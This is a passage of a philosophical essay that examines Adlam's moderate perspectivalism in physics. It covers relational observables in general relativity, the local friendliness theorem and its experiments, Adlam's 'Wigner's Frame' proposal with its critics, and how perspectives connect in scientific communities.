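Part of Adlam's case comes from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who compares using a theory to using a map. A hiker with a perfect map still can't choose a path until she knows where she is on it. Even if the map recorded that a certain hiker knows her position, that wouldn't help her if she didn't know it. *Relational Observables, Quiddities, and Structural Realism* (Adlam 2025) quotes his remark that "describing the having of it is no substitute for the having". Physicists likewise need to know where they are in a theory's description of the world before they can predict what their own instruments will show.

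This explains why people need a perspective to use a theory, but it doesn't show that there are perspectival facts as well as neutral ones. Van Fraassen himself denies that the hiker lacks a special kind of fact that no map could include, and he allows that a scientific account could describe all the facts.

### Comparing Alice with Bob

Adlam's first evidence for neutral facts is Wigner's friend, the puzzle that leads others to strong perspectivalism. Alice sees a single result, while Bob's description includes both. This is puzzling only if quantum theory correctly predicts what each of them will find. If Alice's observations followed other laws, there would be no conflict. Adlam concludes that the puzzle presupposes a fact about how the two perspectives resemble each other. She thinks this fact must be neutral, because nobody can derive the paradox without comparing both perspectives from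 a third-person point of view.

A strong perspectivalist can reply that Bob could set up the puzzle by himself. Relative to him, Alice is a physical system like any other, and people who make measurements report single results that fit quantum theory. He could also assume a common standpoint for the sake of argument, show that it leads to problems, and then reject it.

Here we have only an assumption that quantum theory works equally well for everybody, and no mathematical structure that might represent a neutral fact. Adlam's argument shows that people who use the puzzle to motivate strong perspectivalism usually rely on that assumption and lose much of their motivation without it. The argument is a good objection to one route to strong perspectivalism, but weaker as evidence that neutral facts exist.

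### The Sun, Venus and the horizon

General relativity provides a more direct argument. In this theory, coordinates are only labels for points in spacetime. If we take any history the theory allows and smoothly move everything in some region, including the gravitational field, onto different labels (a diffeomorphism), the result also satisfies the theory's equations. If this result were a genuinely different history, the same beginning and end would be compatible with countless histories in between, and the theory would be indeterministic. Physicists usually avoid this by treating all these versions as one history described in different ways.

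The strength of the gravitational field at a point with certain coordinates is not by itself a real feature of the world, because relabelling the points can change it. Einstein wrote in 1918 that the field at a given place corresponds to something real only in connection with other data. Relabelling does not change the relations between physical things, so physicists look for the content of general relativity in those relations.

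In *Partial observables*, Rovelli introduced two terms for this. A partial observable is a quantity that people have a procedure for measuring. A complete observable is one whose value, or whose probabilities, a theory can predict. His example is a box of cards with a number on each side. Anyone who draws a card can read both numbers, but nobody can predict either. But if the number on the back is always twice the number on the front, we can predict that a card with 3 on the front has 6 on the back. Each number is a partial observable, and the number on the back of a card with 3 on the front is a complete one.

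His astronomical example is the prediction that tomorrow morning, when the Sun is 5 degrees above the horizon, Venus will be at 12 degrees. Astronomers can measure either angle, but they can't predict the angle of Venus unless someone specifies when. In older physics, time is always the number on the front of the card. In general relativity, no quantity has that special role. If a satellite broadcasts its clock time to a base on the ground, the theory relates the satellite's clock to the base's clock, and either can serve as the measure of time for the other.

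Adlam argues that complete observables are "perspective-neutral in the strongest possible sense". They remain the same under every diffeomorphism, belong to no single place and never change. For example, Venus rises through the morning, but the fact that it was at 12 degrees when the Sun was at 5 never changes. On the standard interpretation of general relativity, only complete observables are physically real, so the theory would describe only neutral facts.

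But Rovelli's example depends on a horizon, and horizons differ from place to place. In another town that morning, Venus might be at 14 degrees when the Sun is at 5. The fact that holds for everyone is that Rovelli's two angles occur together relative to this town's horizon. This is a second-order fact, like the fact that the time between the flashes was 4 seconds relative to the ship. *Relational Observables and Physical Perspectivalism in General Relativity* makes a similar criticism of Adlam, objecting that building a quantity out of relations does not settle whether the fact it represents is neutral. It also suggests that rules for translating between frames could connect them without a shared reality behind them.

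General relativity gives no reason to relativise second-order facts, so the neutral interpretation is the natural one if we consider this theory alone. The reasons for relativising them come from quantum theory.

Adlam's other argument from relativity concerns tensors, the mathematical objects in which physicists write the theory's equations. An arrow is one of the simplest kinds. Suppose an arrow on a map runs 3 kilometres east and 4 kilometres north. If we turn the grid so that one axis lies along the arrow, the same arrow has components 5 and 0. Tensors in spacetime work similarly. A person at rest beside an electric charge measures only an electric field, and a person moving past it also measures a magnetic field, but a single tensor yields both sets of numbers. A physicist has to combine the tensor with a frame to get any numbers out of it.

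For this reason, de la Hamette and colleagues, whom Adlam quotes, say that a tensor describes the local physics before anyone chooses a reference frame. Adlam adds that many philosophers of physics would prefer to write all theories of spacetime using tensors, which suggests that they take tensors to describe something real.

The mathematics is compatible with either interpretation, because a tensor has two equivalent definitions. One can define it as an object with different components in different frames, or as a rule that assigns components to every frame consistently. The best reason to believe in the object is that it would explain why the components in different frames fit together, whereas the rule only describes how they fit.

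### One state for every frame

Physicists have no agreed theory of quantum gravity, which would combine quantum theory with general relativity. Many try to build one using a procedure Paul Dirac developed. They start with a large collection of possible quantum states and impose constraints, which remove differences that the theory's symmetries make meaningless. To recover anything an observer could measure, they choose one system as a reference frame and work out the state of everything else relative to it.

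Three particles on a line, with no background space, give a simplified picture. Relative to particle A, suppose that C is 5 metres away and B is in a superposition of being 2 metres and 4 metres away:

$$\text{relative to A:}\quad \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\big(|2\rangle_B+|4\rangle_B\big)\,|5\rangle_C.$$

To switch to B's frame, we subtract B's position from all the others in each part of the superposition:

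$$\text{relative to B:}\quad \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\big(|{-2}\rangle_A|3\rangle_C+|{-4}\rangle_A|1\rangle_C\big).$$

Even whether a particle is in a superposition depends on the reference frame. Relative to A, only B lacks a definite position, but relative to B, both A and C lack one, and their positions are correlated.

The global state, Ψ, contains only the separations between the particles. One can derive each particle's frame from it and use it to convert A's frame into B's. Vanrietvelde and colleagues compare its role to that of spacetime in special relativity, which unifies all individual reference frames. Adlam takes the global state as evidence that a quantum theory of gravity would also contain neutral facts.

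However, the subtraction above gets from A's frame to B's without using Ψ, so one could regard the global state as a convenient summary of the relative ones. Adlam writes that it "simply encodes the collection of relational states", but she thinks the correlations in Ψ are more fundamental because physicists derive the relative states from it. That derivation doesn't show that the relative states depend on Ψ, just as calculating a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow doesn't show that the height depends on the shadow.

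Another problem, known as the clock ambiguity, is that different choices of clock within the same global state can make the rest of the universe seem to obey different laws. Adlam warns that people in such a world would have no reason to think the regularities they observe reflect the right laws.

Adlam's most recent paper, *What is the connection between quantum relationality and symmetry-based relationality?* (2026), weakens the argument further. It explores the hypothesis that quantum states only ever describe partial observables, which would mean that no quantum state is absolute. She calls a quantum state of the whole universe "a significant extrapolation beyond the evidence we actually have", since all the evidence for quantum theory comes from measurements of one part of the universe by another. If the hypothesis is correct, complete observables could still be neutral, but Ψ would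 no longer support her case.

### Observers as parts of the world

A moderate perspectivalist who accepts at least some of this evidence believes that the world exists whether or not anyone has a mind, that observers are physical parts of it, and that neutral facts relate their perspectives to each other.

Adlam also holds that no observer will ever know everything about this world. This claim is plausible for reasons including Breuer's theorem about observers inside the systems they measure, but it does not follow from her definition.

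The least familiar of her claims is that perspectival facts are as fundamental as neutral ones. If space is absolute, an observer perceives only a small part of what the full description of the world contains. But if space consists only of distances between things, the full description contains no positions. Someone who takes particle A as the origin can say that B is at 2 metres, so taking up a perspective adds position, a kind of property that the neutral description lacks.

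This shows that a perspectival description can be more than an extract from the neutral one, but not that the two are equally fundamental, because anyone who knows all the distances can choose A as the origin and work out where B is.

### The border of experience

Critics can object that it is unclear exactly what an observer could "directly" experience. For example, a physicist who sees a track in a detector infers that an electron passed through, and this may or may not count. Adlam also mentions the velocity of an electron relative to her own centre of mass, which is a relative quantity even though she can't see the electron. This is consistent with her definition, which says that empirically meaningful facts are relative but allows other facts to be relative too. However, it means that the term "empirically meaningful" does not separate relative facts from neutral ones.

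Rovelli's prediction about Venus is a more serious difficulty. It is a complete observable, so on Adlam's account it should have no direct empirical content, yet people can check it by looking at the sky. The philosopher of physics John Earman argues that observers must measure such a coincidence of two quantities all at once, because if neither quantity is real by itself, they can't measure the two separately and compare them. Adlam (2024), in *How Do We Observe Relational Observables?*, agreed with him. *Rethinking Symmetry Principles and Partial Observables With Reference Frames* (2024) defends Rovelli's view that people can measure partial observables individually.

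Adlam now thinks both views are partly right. An instrument always interacts with a partial observable, such as the direction of a spin, but the result expresses a complete observable. When a physicist writes down "up", this is short for "the spin is parallel to the instrument's axis".

This suggests that the best reply to the objection is to apply "empirically meaningful" to descriptions rather than facts. "Up" describes the spin as it appears from the laboratory, and the fact it describes is a neutral relation between the spin and the axis. Some vagueness remains, but it may be harmless. In her 2024 paper, Adlam argues that every physical theory needs an account of the observer that identifies where the theory makes contact with experience. In classical physics, that could be the state of a brain at an instant. In general relativity, it has to be something else, because such momentary states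 are not real by themselves. Physicists can therefore settle the border for each theory as they go along.

But if the reply is correct and "up" is a relative description of a neutral fact, it's no longer obvious that any *facts* are relative.

### A world of bare structure

Many realists want science to tell them about stars and electrons, and may be disappointed that the neutral world contains only abstract relations. Structural realists are content with less, because they believe science reveals the structure of the world, meaning how things are related, rather than what they are like in themselves. Some go further and say structure is all there fundamentally is. Adlam interprets complete observables in this way. She thinks the structure is modal, which means that it determines what is possible. For example, given the relation between the Sun and Venus that morning, Venus could not have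 been at 12 degrees without the Sun being at 5.

The mathematician Max Newman raised the classic objection in 1928, in response to Bertrand Russell. Suppose that all we know about three unobservable things is that some relation puts them in order. In logic, any set of ordered pairs counts as a relation. If we call the things $a$, $b$ and $c$, the set

$$\{(a,b),\ (b,c),\ (a,c)\}$$

puts them in order, whatever they are. So we have learned only how many things there are. The same is true of more complicated structures, as long as there are enough things to fill them.

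Adlam reports Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi's reply that modal relations avoid the problem because an arbitrary set of pairs does not determine what is possible. She also reports Quentin Ruyant's objection that bringing in modality only adds the claim that a theory gets observations right in other possible situations too, which someone who believes in nothing beyond possible observations could accept.

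Her own answer is that Newman's argument depends on dividing the world into an observable part and an unobservable part about which we know only structure. On her view, nobody can make that division, because an observation is what it is only through its place in the whole network of relations. For example, "Venus is at 12 degrees" has no content apart from its connection with the Sun, a clock or something else.

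This blocks Newman's argument in its standard form, which is all she claims. But a critic can ask the same question about the entire network, including the observations. If everything in it is only a position in a structure, it is unclear what distinguishes the physical world from a set of numbers with the same structure.

A moderate perspectivalist can also answer that neutral facts are only part of reality. Perspectival facts, such as Alice's seeing "up", could give the structure the concrete content it lacks. This answer works only if those facts are additional to the structure. On Adlam's 2025 account, they instead emerge from it.

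### Realism under another name

Realism is compatible with velocity being relative, so realists may wonder what moderate perspectivalism adds to their view. Adlam (2025) recognises this difficulty in *What Kind of Relationality does Quantum Mechanics Exhibit?* She writes that once someone accepts absolute facts, it is tempting to say that supposed relative facts are really absolute facts about relations. We could simply say that Alice and the electron stand in a certain relation, rather than that the result was "up" relative to Alice.

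The claim that perspectival facts are equally fundamental was supposed to prevent this. But in her 2026 paper, Adlam says that partial observables depend on complete ones and not the other way round, and that ultimately only the complete ones are physically real. That is hard to reconcile with equal fundamentality.

Adlam's best reply is to accept that the view is a kind of realism and point out that it conflicts with other kinds. Supporters of the many-worlds interpretation take the quantum state to describe the whole universe from outside. She suggests that a moderate perspectivalist could accuse them of "excessive impersonality", Nagel's term for forgetting that one is also a creature with a particular point of view. People devised the formalism to describe what creatures like us find when we interact with things, and the evidence doesn't require us to read it as a description of everything.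 Adlam makes a similar complaint about theories in which measurement makes a real quantum wave collapse. Physicists succeeded in treating sound waves as real, but the same approach may not work for quantum states.

These disagreements about what physics describes are substantial, so moderate perspectivalism is more than a new name for what every realist already believes. But the complaint about many worlds applies equally to Ψ, which is also a quantum state of everything. A moderate perspectivalist who makes that complaint should drop the argument from quantum gravity and rely on general relativity for evidence of neutral facts.

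## Whether quantum theory leaves room for the moderate position

Moderate perspectivalists believe in some neutral facts, and facts about who saw what are obvious candidates. If Alice finds in her sealed laboratory that an electron's spin is up, one might grant that the spin is up only relative to her, and still think it is true for everyone that she found it up. In *Testing the reality of Wigner's friend's observations*, Bong, Utreras-Alarcón and colleagues (2019) proved that neutral facts about what observers see conflict with quantum theory, given two other assumptions that most physicists would like to keep. Their result, the local friendliness theorem, extends Wigner's puzzle about Alice and Bob to four people.

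### Two friends and two outsiders

Alice and Chidi are in sealed laboratories far apart, with Bob outside Alice's and Divya outside Chidi's. Alice and Chidi each receive one electron from an entangled pair, so the electrons have a joint quantum state but neither has a definite state of its own. Alice and Chidi each measure the vertical spin of their electron.

Bob can then either open the door and ask Alice what she saw, or undo her measurement and then measure the electron's horizontal spin himself. Undoing her measurement returns the laboratory to its earlier state and erases her memory of the result. Divya has the same choice with Chidi.

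The original proof uses inequalities that limit how strongly the results can be correlated. Riedel, in *Is Quantum Relativism Untameable?*, sets out a simpler version by David Schmid and colleagues, in which the electrons start in the state

$$\tfrac{1}{\sqrt3}\big(|\text{up, up}\rangle+|\text{up, down}\rangle+|\text{down, up}\rangle\big),$$

with Alice's electron listed first. Quantum theory makes a prediction for each combination of choices.

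| Bob | Divya | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Asks Alice | Asks Chidi | Alice and Chidi never both report "down" |
| Asks Alice | Measures horizontally | If Alice reports "up", Divya never finds "left" |
| Measures horizontally | Asks Chidi | If Chidi reports "up", Bob never finds "left" |
| Measures horizontally | Measures horizontally | Bob and Divya both find "left" in one run out of twelve |

Alice and Chidi never both report "down" because no part of the state has both electrons down. If Alice's electron is up, Chidi's is in the equal superposition that always gives "right" in a horizontal measurement. The same is true with the electrons swapped. The state for "left" is like the one for "right" but with a minus sign in front of "down", so the probability that Bob and Divya both find "left" is

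$$\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt3}\times\frac{1-1-1}{2}\right)^2=\frac{1}{12}.$$

Suppose Bob and Divya both find "left". Bob never finds "left" when Chidi sees "up", so Chidi must have seen "down". Divya never finds "left" when Alice sees "up", so Alice must have seen "down" too. But Alice and Chidi never both see "down".

### What the argument assumes

The argument treats what Alice and Chidi saw as a fact about that run, even though Bob and Divya have erased every trace of it. Bong and colleagues call this assumption the absoluteness of observed events, meaning that an observed event is "a real single event, and not relative to anything ...".

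The argument also takes predictions about runs in which Bob or Divya asks a question and applies them to a run in which neither does. This is legitimate only if their choices make no difference to what their friends saw earlier or to what happens in the other laboratory. Two assumptions guarantee this. The first is that Bob and Divya choose freely, so nothing has arranged for Chidi's result to match the choice Divya is about to make. The second is locality, the assumption that a choice does not affect the probability of a distant result if light has no time to travel between them. Haddara and Cavalcanti (2022) proved a version without probabilities in *A possibilistic no-go theorem on the Wigner's friend paradox*. It assumes only that a choice cannot change which events are *possible* in places that a light signal from it could not reach.

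Quantum theory must also apply to observers, since otherwise Bob could not undo Alice's measurement and expect the results in the table. The last assumption, which physicists call tracking, is that when Bob asks Alice what she saw, her answer is correct. Zwirn warns in *Non-Absoluteness, Tracking, and Intersubjectivity in Perspectival Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics* that people who deny absolute events often reintroduce them by assuming tracking without noticing.

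The four predictions in the table still apply if quantum theory only predicts results that a single person can compare. Nobody can compare the results Bob and Divya find with the ones they have erased, but no line of the table requires that. Each line is about two results that Bob and Divya obtain in the same run, and Divya can tell Bob hers afterwards. They could choose any of the four combinations in any run, so over many runs all four predictions have to be right for Bob alone.

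The local friendliness theorem is stronger than the one John Bell published in 1964, which also shows that quantum theory conflicts with a set of plausible assumptions. Bell's theorem requires an extra assumption, such as that the results of all measurements, including those nobody performs, are settled in advance. Many physicists keep locality by denying that assumption. They can't answer the local friendliness theorem this way, because Alice and Chidi actually perform their measurements.

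### Photons and quantum computers as friends

Nobody knows how to undo a measurement that a person has made, so Bong and colleagues tested the inequalities using a photon's path in place of each friend. They produced pairs of photons with entangled polarisations (polarisation is the direction in which light's electric field oscillates). On each side, an optical component sent the photon along one of two paths depending on its polarisation, so the path recorded the polarisation. In place of asking the friend for the result, the experimenters inserted a mirror and detected which path the photon had taken. To undo the friend's measurement, they removed the mirror and let the two paths merge again. They then measured the polarisation in a different direction.

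The experimenters used three settings on each side, which makes nine combinations, and recorded about 91,000 pairs for each. They repeated this with different amounts of entanglement, on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0.80 and 0.81, the results violated one of Bell's inequalities but none of the 932 local friendliness inequalities, which confirms that these are harder to violate. The first violation of a local friendliness inequality came at 0.87. Every data point except the one at 0.81 was at least two standard deviations from the limit it tested.

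Massimiliano Proietti and colleagues had already reported a six-photon experiment in *Experimental test of local observer-independence* (2019). It violated an earlier inequality of Brukner's by five standard deviations. But Bong and colleagues point out that this inequality can be derived without mentioning what the friends observed, so a critic could respond to the violation by denying that unperformed measurements have results.

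It is doubtful that a photon's path counts as an observer, because nothing reads or uses the record it carries. *Are Events Absolute?* (2025) calls it highly contestable that an interaction with a photon is similar to a measurement. Rovelli can't dismiss the experiment on these grounds, since he counts any physical system as an observer. Someone who thinks that only people's observations are absolute can accept the photon results without changing that view.

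More recent experiments have used quantum computers. *Towards violations of Local Friendliness with quantum computers* (2024) describes friends made of several qubits and rates them by "branch factor", one measure of how much a system resembles an observer. An IBM processor produced violations up to a branch factor of 4, and a Quantinuum processor did so up to 16.

In the newest experiment, reported in *Extended Wigner's Friend Scenarios with Agent-like Observers on Quantum Computers*, Laux and Cavalcanti (2026) tried to make the friend behave more like an agent instead of making it larger. One of their programs switches a device on or off depending on what it measures. Another uses one measurement result to guess the next, and a third program uses the first result to decide how much to bet. All of them violated the inequality on an IBM processor. However, the researchers had worked out the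 betting policy themselves, and the program only carried it out.

Laux and Cavalcanti also consider errors that corrupt the friend's record before anyone reads it. Under their inequality, a certain combination of correlations cannot exceed 0, but if the friend misreports in up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of runs, the limit rises to $4\varepsilon$. Quantum theory allows at most $2\sqrt2-2$, or about 0.83, so an error rate of 21 per cent would be enough to explain even the largest violation.

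The most ambitious proposal is to use a human-level AI on a large quantum computer as the friend, but according to *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (2026), conclusive tests with genuine observers are far from feasible.

### The contradiction returns for relative facts

Strong perspectivalists often cite the theorem in their favour. The contradiction arises when we put all four people's results on one list. They say there is no such list if Alice's result is a fact only relative to Alice.

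A more cautious response makes the results relative but keeps the second-order facts neutral, as special relativity does. Riedel calls a view "tame" if it accepts neutral second-order facts and says that observers can learn each other's results. When Bob asks Alice what she saw, the answer he hears, relative to him, must match her result, relative to her. Riedel calls all other relativism about quantum results "feral".

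Tame relativism is easier to state and to understand than a view on which relativity iterates without end. But Riedel shows that it leads to the same contradiction:

1. Write down Alice's result relative to Alice, Chidi's relative to Chidi, Bob's relative to Bob and Divya's relative to Divya. If second-order facts are neutral, these four entries make up one list that is the same for everyone.
2. Bob can use quantum theory to predict his own results, relative to himself, including what Divya will tell him.
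3. Since observers can learn each other's results, the predictions in the table apply to the entries on the list.
4. Bob's and Divya's choices do not affect earlier or distant entries, so the predictions hold whichever choices they make.
5. In one run out of twelve when both measure horizontally, Bob's entry is "left" and so is Divya's. Alice's and Chidi's entries must then both be "down", which quantum theory rules out.

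Riedel calls this the "local vengefulness" theorem and admits that it is in a sense trivial, because the mathematics is the same as before. Besides denying that there is a list of absolute results, relativists have to explain which kinds of reasoning about relative results are still allowed. If they allow the same reasoning as before, the contradiction is likely to come back.

Adding more levels of relativity does not help if the number of levels is finite. Suppose only claims of the form "relative to Alice, relative to Alice, the spin was down" are neutral. We can list four such claims and repeat the argument, and we could do the same with fifty-four levels.

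Tame relativists might say that the description of the experiment is relative too. Perhaps Alice makes a measurement relative to Bob but not relative to herself, in which case there is no result to enter for her. Riedel replies that if Bob asks her, the answer he hears has to match a result she has relative to herself. It would be strange if she had a result only because Bob later decided to ask.

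Defenders of relational quantum mechanics prefer to reject the list. Cavalcanti, Di Biagio and Rovelli (2023), in *On the consistency of relative facts*, respond to a similar argument with three friends and three outsiders, which Lawrence and colleagues had presented as a proof that relative facts do not exist. Call the friends' results $A_1$, $A_2$ and $A_3$ and the outsiders' results $B_1$, $B_2$ and $B_3$, each either +1 or −1. Quantum theory seems to require

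$$B_1B_2B_3=1,\quad B_1A_2A_3=-1,\quad A_1B_2A_3=-1,\quad A_1A_2B_3=-1.$$

If we multiply the four left-hand sides, every result appears twice, so the product is 1, but the product of the right-hand sides is −1. Cavalcanti and his co-authors reply that each equation holds only for someone who compares those three results, and nobody can compare all six. They say one can either deny that the full list is part of reality, or count it as real and give up one of the other assumptions behind the no-go theorems.

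Riedel does not think unlimited relativity automatically avoids the contradiction. To know whether it does, we would need precise rules for how people may reason about results that are relative at every level, and nobody has provided them.

### Which neutral facts are at risk

The contradiction concerns only one kind of neutral fact, a complete record of what each observer found in each run. It doesn't extend to facts about the geometry of spacetime. The proof even relies on such facts, because the claim that Bob's choice can't affect Divya's result depends on which events a light signal could reach. A strong perspectivalist can treat this geometry as relative too, but the theorem is no reason to do so.

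So a moderate perspectivalist can keep neutral facts about spacetime and let the facts about who saw what be relative at every level. But this abandons part of Adlam's case, the neutral fact that quantum theory correctly predicts what both Alice and Bob find. In the experiment above, the theory predicts that Alice will see "up" in about two-thirds of the runs. If there is no neutral fact about what she sees in any single run, it is hard to see how it could be a neutral fact that she sees "up" that often. The laws of quantum theory could be neutral, but that would not settle whether anyone's experience agrees with them.

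A moderate perspectivalist who wants to keep facts about who saw what has to give up something else.

| What to give up | Example | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum theory for observers | Theories in which large objects lose their superpositions | Quantum theory fails somewhere between photons and people |
| Locality | Bohm's theory | Choices affect distant results faster than light |
| Free choice | Theories in which later choices influence earlier results | As of 2019, none reproduced all the predictions of quantum theory |
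| Single results | The many-worlds interpretation | Alice sees "up" in one branch and "down" in another |
| Tracking | Views on which each observer is confined to their own results | What Bob hears from Alice may not be what she saw |

All of these are consistent with Adlam's definition, but some remove the quantum reason for being a perspectivalist. If Bohm is right, for example, Alice's result is a fact that Bob doesn't know yet. Riedel makes a similar point about tame relativists. If they escape his theorem by giving up locality for relative results, they have to explain why they accept locality in the original theorem. Otherwise, that theorem no longer supports relativism.

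### Laboratories with no definite orientation

Riedel reports that in 2024 Adlam thought the combined assumption of locality and free choice was the one to give up. Adlam has since looked for a way to keep it. *Wigner's Frame* (Adlam 2025) starts from the fact that "the spin is up" can mean two things. Alice compares the electron's spin with a rod in her laboratory and sees that it is parallel or antiparallel to the rod. Which way the spin points relative to Bob's rod, outside the laboratory, is a separate question.

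Let $A_I$ be +1 if Alice sees "parallel" and −1 if she sees "antiparallel". Let $A_R$ be +1 if her rod points the same way as Bob's and −1 if it points the opposite way. The direction of the spin relative to Bob is then

$$A_E = A_I \times A_R.$$

If Alice sees "parallel" but her laboratory is upside down relative to Bob, for example, the spin is down relative to him.

Physicists normally assume that the rods stay aligned, so that $A_I$ and $A_E$ are always equal. Adlam suggests that when Alice is completely isolated and measures a spin that has no definite direction relative to Bob, her laboratory loses its definite orientation relative to him. If she sees "parallel", Bob should write

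$$\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\,|\text{up, Alice saw parallel}\rangle+\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\,|\text{down, Alice saw parallel, laboratory inverted}\rangle.$$

Alice has seen the same thing in both parts of this superposition. She notices nothing odd, because everything in the laboratory has the same orientation as she does. But Bob can still detect interference between the two parts.

In the run that caused the trouble, Bob and Divya both find "left", and Alice and Chidi may both have seen "antiparallel". According to Adlam, this is consistent with quantum theory, because the rule that the spins are never both down is about directions relative to Bob's and Divya's rods. The laboratories' orientations become definite only if Bob and Divya measure them, which they can't do in a run where they undo their friends' measurements. So in that run there is no fact about whether the spins were up or down relative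 to directions outside the laboratories.

There must be no fact about the orientation. If the laboratory had an orientation that Bob merely didn't know, $A_R$ and $A_E$ would both have values in every run, and the contradiction would return. Adlam also accepts that some non-locality remains, of the kind familiar from Bell's theorem.

Adlam also uses this idea to argue that relativisation does not continue forever. She proposes that a property is relative only if some symmetry of physics changes it. Rotating Alice's whole laboratory changes the direction of the spin relative to Bob, but not the angle between the spin and her rod. "The spin is parallel to Alice's rod" therefore does not have to be relativised to a perspective. An endless series of relativisations would require an endless series of new symmetries, for which physicists have no evidence.

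If this is right, the facts about who saw what are neutral. That is awkward for moderate perspectivalism as Adlam defined it, which treats what someone directly experiences as relative. In *Wigner's Frame*, Alice's experience is absolute, and only the orientation of her laboratory is relative.

### Whether Adlam changes the theory and the experiment

Di Biagio and de la Hamette (2026) argue in *Adlam's Frame* that the proposal avoids the theorem by making two changes to quantum theory and one to the experiment.

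The first change is that what an observer has seen is never in a superposition. In standard quantum theory, Alice's memory becomes entangled with the electron, as any other record would. If her memory is always definite, Bob's experiments on it cannot give the results that Bong and colleagues derived.

The second change is that isolated laboratories can turn upside down. Di Biagio and de la Hamette show that standard quantum theory does not require this. They model Alice's rod as an object with a large spin $j$. The part of the final state in which the measurement is inaccurate or disturbs the rod has a probability of at most $(4j+1)/(2j+1)^2$. For $j=1{,}000$ this bound is about 0.1 per cent, and it approaches zero as $j$ increases. Alice could even keep telling Bob which way her rod points, since this reveals nothing about her result.

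Adlam's change to the experiment troubles them most. In the original version, Bob opens the door and writes down Alice's answer. He can copy the word "parallel" without knowing which way her rod points. In Adlam's version, he records the direction of the spin relative to his own rod. The strong correlations Adlam recovers are therefore between directions outside the laboratories, and do not depend on what Alice and Chidi saw.

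Adlam's next paper, *The Reference System Loophole* (2026), does not fully answer this objection. Adlam says clearly that the proposal modifies standard quantum mechanics and that the existing theory of quantum reference frames cannot implement it. She maintains that quantum theory does not unambiguously predict the correlation between what Alice sees and what Divya finds, because they use different rods. Di Biagio and de la Hamette reply that physicists can calculate such correlations even when the relation between two frames is in a superposition.

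She also offers a simple model in which what Alice and Chidi see is random and uncorrelated, like two coin tosses. If we apply it to the electrons above, Bob and Divya will hear "antiparallel" from both friends in a quarter of the runs in which they ask. Standard quantum theory predicts that this never happens when the rods are aligned. Other models might give different figures. But since Adlam accepts that there is a complete list of what everyone saw, along with locality and free choice as the theorem uses them, at least one of the four standard predictions has to fail for the friends' answers. Her proposal therefore looks more like a version of the view that quantum theory fails for observers than like a new solution.

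The approach also has to work for measurements that have nothing to do with direction. Alice might check whether an atom has decayed, and turning her laboratory upside down would not change the result. Adlam thinks every quantity that can be in a superposition may be relative to some reference system, even if it doesn't look that way. Di Biagio and de la Hamette object that the distance between the electron and the nucleus in a hydrogen atom stays the same however one moves or turns the atom, yet chemistry depends on that distance being in a superposition. To treat it as relative, Adlam would need a symmetry that nobody has discovered.

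Adlam argues that even people who find her proposal implausible should prefer it to the view that events are relative. On that view, when Bob asks Alice what she saw, he does not learn an absolute fact about what she saw, and Adlam doubts that science could survive this. Di Biagio and de la Hamette think it could, because people can still reach agreement by interacting with each other and with the world, much as two objects can be at rest relative to each other even though there is no absolute rest.

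## What connects one perspective to another

Hardly anyone has tested quantum theory without relying on other people's results. Adlam (2022), in *Does Science need Intersubjectivity?*, points out that many defenders of relative facts are theorists who have spent little time in laboratories. Even experimenters have to rely on others to know that the theory has worked in much the same way around the world for the last hundred years. If the facts differ from one observer to the next, it is hard to see how physicists can rely on each other like this.

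Moderate perspectivalists can say that neutral facts connect the perspectives. Strong perspectivalists need a connection that holds only relative to something, or they have to explain how science can do without one.

### What a community can know

Philosophers who think that all knowledge comes from a perspective have often said that a community can do better than its members. According to Adlam, Helen Longino argued in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) that discussing and criticising each other's ideas is part of what makes scientists' work science, and helps average out individual limitations and biases. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe estimate the height of the office building at 27, 31 and 32 metres, and its real height is 30. Their average is correct, although each estimate is wrong. But if all three had used the same faulty scale, which added 2 metres to every estimate, the average would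 have been 32. To remove an error they all share, someone has to question the scale.

Nietzsche's remark about using more eyes suggests how that might happen. On Lanier Anderson's reading, which Adlam quotes, people can get closer to "objectivity" by exploiting the differences between perspectives and using each to overcome the limitations of others. If somebody lowers a rope from the roof and measures 30 metres, the mismatch shows that something is wrong with either the rope or the scale. People can then find out which, rather than just adding a fourth number to the average.

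Adlam concludes that a community's knowledge is not a view from any particular place, because it is spread over many people, places and times. It may still fall short of a view from nowhere, since humans may share limitations that no amount of discussion can remove. A strong perspectivalist can accept all this and add that the facts a community discovers hold only relative to that community.

### Facts for a group

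Evans, in *Perspectival Objectivity*, asks whether the sky was red at sunset on a beach 500 million years ago, when there was nobody to see it. Very different mixtures of light can produce the same signal in the human optic nerve, so a banana and a teacup can look exactly the same yellow while reflecting different mixtures. The light over the ancient beach was really there, but it counts as red only because of how human eyes respond to such light. Still, anyone with normal human vision would have seen the same colours.

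Evans calls this perspectival objectivity. The colour depends partly on an agent's perspective, but similar agents cannot help sharing that perspective, so there is a fact about the colour that they can all agree on. He thinks the difference between cause and effect is another example. Following the philosopher Huw Price, he traces this difference to all human agents knowing about the past but not the future. A scientific theory or a personal preference need not have this kind of objectivity, because people can differ over it.

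Evans hopes this idea will make relative facts in quantum theory less alarming. If results like the local friendliness theorem show only that facts depend on a perspective all humans share, scientists can be as objective as they need to be. But Alice and Bob are both human and have the same senses, and the theorem is about differences between them. Evans also lets the experimental arrangement help define a perspective, an idea he connects with the physicist Niels Bohr. That gives Alice and Bob different perspectives, but then they no longer share the one that was supposed to make their results objective.

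Richard Healey uses physics to draw the boundary of the group. On his view, as Adlam describes it, quantum states and results are relative to a "decoherence environment". This is a region of spacetime where decoherence, the effect of constant contact with air and light, has made some quantity stable enough for physicists to say that it has a value. When a pointer comes to rest at 7 on a dial, for example, light and air molecules carry traces of its position round the room almost at once, and the pointer is at 7 for everyone there. Decoherence spreads so quickly among large objects that all of humanity probably belongs to one environment, and only someone as well sealed off as Alice would be outside it.

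### Relative to whom do people share information?

Adlam thinks both proposals can help the moderate perspectivalist but not the strong one. A group has a common perspective only because of certain facts about its members: what they are like, what situation they are in, how their access to the world is limited, and whether they can exchange information. Strong perspectivalists have to say what these facts are relative to. If Ana, Ben and Chloe have told each other by telephone what they can see of the building, for example, what is that fact relative to? Adlam considers three possible answers and rejects them all.

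- Relative to one member. If it is true only relative to Ana that the three of them share the information, then the sharing is just one more fact relative to Ana. It can't make the information any more objective than everything else that holds relative to her.
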